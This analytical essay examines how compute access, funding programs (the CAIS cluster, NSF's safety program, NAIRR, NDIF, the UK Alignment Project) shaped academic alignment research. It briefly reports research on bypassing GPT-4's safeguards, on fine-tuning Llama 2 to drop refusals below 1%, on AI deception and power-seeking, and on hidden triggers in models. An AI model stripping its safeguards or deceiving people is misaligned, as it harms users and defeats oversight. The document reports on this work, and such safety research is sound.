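An academic with one good GPU could examine GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-J two years later. OPT matched GPT-3's size in 2022, but running it without compression took five GPUs, and the typical academic in a 2024 survey could use only four. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published copies of each Pythia model saved throughout training, so academics could study how a model's behavior develops without paying for the training run.

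Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked at which models interpretability researchers used. They took 184 papers from a recent review of the field and compared the largest open model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%.

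A small group of papers did study models that scored 70% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a lack of capable open models explains only part of the gap, since most researchers kept using weak models after better ones were available. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure were also obstacles. A lab with A100s or H100s can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. To study larger models, researchers usually have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experimental code to match.

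Compute limits would produce roughly this pattern, but so could convenience. Researchers already had tools and published results for small models such as GPT-2, which also needed little compute. A researcher tracing how a model completes a sentence may sensibly choose the smallest model that can complete it. Some of the papers from early 2023 must also have been started before LLaMA existed.

The survey's 184 papers are a substantial literature, which suggests that researchers were not generally reluctant to study how models work. But the survey doesn't show how many of these researchers were interested in safety, and some of them worked at companies.

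### A free cluster for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety (2023), a US nonprofit that does its own research and supports other people's, opened a computing cluster in February 2023. It gave outside researchers free access because it believed the cost and difficulty of running large models often kept them from doing advanced safety research.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 32 machines with eight 80 GB A100s each, or 256 GPUs. A single machine could run OPT's largest version with 290 GB of memory left over. The links between machines carry 1,600 gigabits per second, eight times the speed of Delta's network. The center also has a dedicated team to help users, which few professors could afford to hire.

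The cluster would supply about 1.7 million GPU-hours if it ran continuously for nine months. Divided equally among the 63 projects, that is about 27,000 GPU-hours each, more than the 20,000 that the illustrative NSF grant could buy over three years. The real average was lower if some GPUs sat idle or the center's own staff used part of the cluster.

Users of the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster had published 32 papers by November 2023. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported 77 more the following year, for a total of 109, and said the cluster had supported about 350 researchers. In a 2023 user survey, 70% of the labs that responded said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it had sped up their research significantly.

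These answers are encouraging but weak evidence, because people who receive something free have a reason to praise it and the center gave no response rate. The phrase "in its current scope" also leaves open that a lab might have done a smaller version of the study.

The list of papers shows how much the projects varied. The Center for AI Safety describes eight of them in some detail:

- Three tested chatbots' safeguards or general trustworthiness. One found an automatic way around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models.
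- Two dealt with dishonesty or unethical behavior. One detected lies by asking a model unrelated questions afterward, and the other measured whether AI systems deceive people or seek power in complex environments.
- One found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.
- Two were about ordinary software security: detecting Android malware, and finding vulnerable code.

By the definition used here, the two papers on dishonesty or unethical behavior are clearly alignment research and the two on software security are not. The others are harder to classify. The center itself argued in a 2024 paper that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so counting papers labelled "safety" can overstate how much distinct safety research exists.

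One of the chatbot papers also shows that a project could use the cluster without needing much of it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to follow harmful instructions, reducing its refusal rate to below 1% on a budget of a few hundred dollars, which an ordinary grant could have paid for. They could not have done this without Llama 2's parameters, which Meta had released.

The cluster suited small and medium experiments better than pre-training. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*, no job can run for more than 48 hours without special permission, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Training GPT-3 would take all 256 A100s about four and a half months, during which nobody else could use them, so the cluster did little to change who could build a large model.

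Professors were an important source of demand. The center lists 16 professors it supports, 12 of them at American universities, including Berkeley, Stanford and Wisconsin–Madison. Scott Niekum, who had the NSF award for research on human preferences, co-wrote one of the papers that used the cluster. This suggests that a researcher could combine a federal grant with donated GPUs, though a co-author in another lab may have used the cluster instead.

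The Center for AI Safety later restricted access to its cluster. According to *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the center has limited capacity, gives priority to professors and has closed applications. By September 2025, it was accepting new outside users only if they had a safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. More people apparently wanted the GPUs than the center could serve. This supports the idea that a lack of compute limited this group's work, but a free service would probably have a waiting list even if its users could have managed with less compute.

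### Safety money without GPUs

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program set aside money for safety research but offered no computing resources. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures and planned to award $20 million over two rounds. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over four. Both limits exceeded the $600,000 then available for a Small award.

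The Center for AI Safety says it helped initiate and advise a $20 million NSF fund for AI safety, which must be this program, since the amount and subject match. This modestly supports the idea that NSF had been reluctant to take up the topic, since it started the program only with private partners and encouragement.

The program's scope clearly included alignment. Among the failures researchers should prevent, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. NSF also mentioned methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find bad behavior that ordinary tests miss. The program excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which DARPA and IARPA had been funding for years.

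In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. The table groups them based on their titles and NSF's summaries. A project counts as generative AI if either mentions generative AI or generating output in sequence, as a language model does.

| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Robots, vehicles or power grids | 3 | Princeton; Virginia; Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
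| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Other methods for systems in unfamiliar conditions | 4 | Wisconsin–Madison; Illinois with South Carolina; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Nebraska–Lincoln with Augusta |

The Harvard project was theoretical and aimed to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior. The UCLA project's goals included aligning AI systems with human values. Some of the other projects may also have studied language models, since a summary of one or two sentences leaves out a lot.

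The awards were big enough to pay for research on language models, so limited compute may not explain why few of the projects needed large models. With the same salaries and 50% overhead as in the illustrative budget, a full $800,000 Foundation award leaves about $230,000 after one student, summer salary and travel. That would pay for 153,000 GPU-hours at $1.50 each, probably enough to reproduce the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Professors could spend the money this way, though most would fund a second student instead.

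NSF's requirements are probably a better explanation. Every proposal had to define safety precisely for the whole system, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and include a plan to test that claim rigorously. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections. Synergy projects also needed experiments on a real system.

Robotics engineers are used to these requirements. They can state a precise rule, such as "the robot never comes within one meter of a person", and try to prove that a controller obeys it. Nobody has an equally precise rule for "the model never misleads its user". NSF accepted empirical evidence, so a language model researcher could meet its conditions by measuring failure rates, but the format favored people from control engineering and formal verification.

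Michael Littman of NSF gave a similar impression of the program's priorities when he told Federal News Network that the aim was software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. The outlet compared the approach to safety engineering for bridges and airplanes. This description fits a self-driving car well but a chatbot less well, because a chatbot can mislead its users from the first day without adapting to any new data.

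The program was also small compared with NSF's other spending on AI. GovCIO reports that NSF funded over $800 million of AI-related activities in fiscal year 2023, including about 500 new projects. The first round of safety awards was less than 1.4% of that amount, and some of the award money may have come from the philanthropic partners.

Academics and others responded when given a well-defined safety problem. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety helped host a competition on detecting hidden triggers in models and provoking bad behavior from language models. Over 125 teams made more than 3,400 submissions. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed had also wanted a specific research question first.

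### The first NAIRR projects

The NAIRR pilot offered computing to researchers in every field, but in its first call NSF and the Department of Energy invited applications for projects that would advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk. The agencies chose 35 projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that 27 were to use NSF-funded systems and eight were to use Energy Department systems, including the Summit supercomputer.

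The agencies interpreted the theme broadly. CDO Magazine gives seven examples of the projects' topics:

- the safety and security of language models
- privacy in models that several organizations train together
- synthetic data that protects privacy
- the security of medical images
- damage to permafrost, mapped from satellite images
- general-purpose models for aquatic science
- identification of agricultural pests

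Only the first example is close to alignment, and it also covers attacks by outsiders. The next three concern privacy or data security, and the last three apply AI to the environment or farming. The examples come from publicity about the awards, so they were probably chosen to show variety and can't show what percentage of projects are on safety.

These examples show how a general program can dilute a theme. "Trustworthy" can describe an accurate permafrost map as well as an honest chatbot. An alignment group that applied for GPU time was competing with projects on all these subjects, even in a round advertised as being about safety. If few alignment groups received time, the cause could have been reluctant reviewers, strong competition or a lack of applications.

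NSF now lists four main goals for the NAIRR, one of which is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". The Task Force's plan had referred only to trustworthy AI. An applicant who wants to study a model's internals can now cite a stated goal of the program.

### Remote access to large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open models on shared GPUs and lets researchers inspect them over the internet. It is meant to help interpretability researchers who had been limited to small models. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it and said that academia did not yet have this kind of access to the most advanced language models. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* reported the grant in May 2024.

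Unlike an ordinary API, NDIF lets users read and change a model's activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built the system, describe how an experiment works:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary Python code that state which internal values to read or change. A free program called NNsight interprets the code.
2. NNsight doesn't run the experiment right away. It records the instructions as a graph, a map of each calculation and the values it depends on.
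3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already in memory. If the model occupies several groups of GPUs, each group receives the graph.
4. NDIF runs the model with the researcher's instructions inserted at the right points and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three internal values in one layer to 10, which changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". To run the same experiment on a much larger model, the researcher changes the model's name and the location of the values, and NDIF divides the model among GPUs.

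Sharing one copy of a model saves memory. On an ordinary supercomputer, each research group loads its own copy, so ten groups studying the largest version of Llama 3.1 at the same time would need 110 GPUs with 80 GB each. If they share one copy, they need only 11, though each group may have to wait longer for results.

The system therefore needs little hardware. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines that each have four A40s, which are older and smaller. That makes 32 GPUs, an eighth of the number in the Center for AI Safety's cluster. The eight H200s have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, enough to hold the largest Llama model, which takes up 810 GB. Researchers can also use DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

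According to the same page, more than 110 published papers had used NDIF or NNsight by June 2026. This count probably overstates the effect of the shared GPUs, because NNsight also runs on a lab's own machines and many of the papers may have used it that way. The share of these papers that studied models too large for their researchers' own hardware would be a better measure.

NDIF is good evidence that by 2024 NSF was willing to fund research on the internals of language models. Its $9 million in funding was equal to more than four-fifths of the total for the first 11 safety awards. NSF presented the project mainly as basic science with many uses, but NSF's program director also said it would help researchers explore how to make language models safe and secure, in line with President Biden's executive order on AI. A proposal for a national alignment laboratory might have been harder to fund.

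David Bau, the Northeastern professor who leads NDIF, co-authored five papers on the list from the Center for AI Safety's cluster. His group was using donated GPUs for this type of research before or around the time that NSF paid for a national service, though this doesn't show that the cluster led to the grant.

NDIF hosts only open models, so researchers still can't use it to look inside GPT-6 Astra or Claude. It also isn't designed for building new models, so comparing two sets of pre-training data remains as expensive as before.

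### The UK's Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund that offered both money and compute for alignment research. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gives its size as over £15 million. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) adds that projects could receive up to £1 million each and that Amazon Web Services was providing £5 million in cloud credits. The call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, promised experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

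The fund grew quickly, reaching more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and the government planned a second round for that summer.

If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, or about $600,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's pledge. That equals the old ceiling for a Small NSF award. If AISI divided the cloud credits equally and counted them separately from the £27 million, they would add about $110,000 of computing per project, nearly four times the $30,000 in the illustrative NSF budget. Groups that run large experiments could get much more, because theorists need almost none.

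Much of the fund's scope is theoretical. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among its subjects. Researchers in most of these fields need few GPUs. If researchers had lacked only compute, a fund with generous cloud credits would probably have attracted mainly machine learning experiments. The broader mix suggests that they also lacked an explicit invitation and money for salaries.

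But AISI wanted this mix, so it may reflect the funder's choices more than the applicants'. Its call invited researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, just as NSF's conditions had favored researchers who prove results about robots. Both programs show how much a funder can influence a small field by how it describes the problem.

OpenAI said that companies like itself are best placed to do research that depends on large amounts of compute and advanced models, while outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans. This division of work is a reasonable description of the current situation, but it would leave the testing of frontier models mostly to their developers. OpenAI also said that its money would not influence which projects AISI selected.

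AISI's fund and NSF's program both funded safety research, but AISI's fund was more than three times as large as NSF's first round and supported more than five times as many projects. The comparison is inexact because AISI's fund is international, NSF's program is American, and the two sets of awards were made more than two years apart. Still, AISI's awards show that a government agency could find dozens of alignment projects it considered worth funding once it asked specifically for alignment work.

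### How ChatGPT complicates the comparison

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, the Center for AI Safety opened its cluster and NSF invited proposals for its safety program. Any rise in academic alignment research after that month could therefore be due to open models, free GPUs, new money or the public attention that followed ChatGPT.

Because of that attention, students wanted to study language models, reviewers had used one, and funders had a reason to act that they could explain to Congress or a board. Some of the events may also have caused others, since a philanthropy is more likely to donate GPUs to a field that students are already trying to enter. NSF had probably started planning its program before ChatGPT, because a joint call with outside partners takes time to prepare, but the applicants wrote their proposals afterward.

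The cluster's users published 2.4 times as many papers in 2024 as in 2023, but they might have published many more even without more GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that the share of conference papers on foundation models grew much faster over roughly the same period, from 2% to 35%.

Comparing accepted and rejected applicants to the cluster would be more convincing. If accepted groups published an average of four papers and similar groups that narrowly missed out published three, the cluster would account for about a quarter of its users' papers. The center presumably has records of who applied, and it could also compare the size of the models each group studied.

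Some of the existing evidence is less affected by this problem because it all dates from after ChatGPT's release. Interest in language models was high by then, and capable ones were free to download, yet most interpretability papers still used weak models. A lack of interest can't easily explain that, so the remaining explanations are hardware, engineering and convenience. ChatGPT should also have pushed applicants to NSF's program toward language models, yet only two of the 11 projects were clearly about generative AI.

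The years before ChatGPT are a useful comparison because public attention was low and the open models were small. Interpretability was already popular with language researchers in spring 2022, before the safety cluster, NSF's program or NDIF existed. Researchers could do much of this work on models like GPT-2 and GPT-J.
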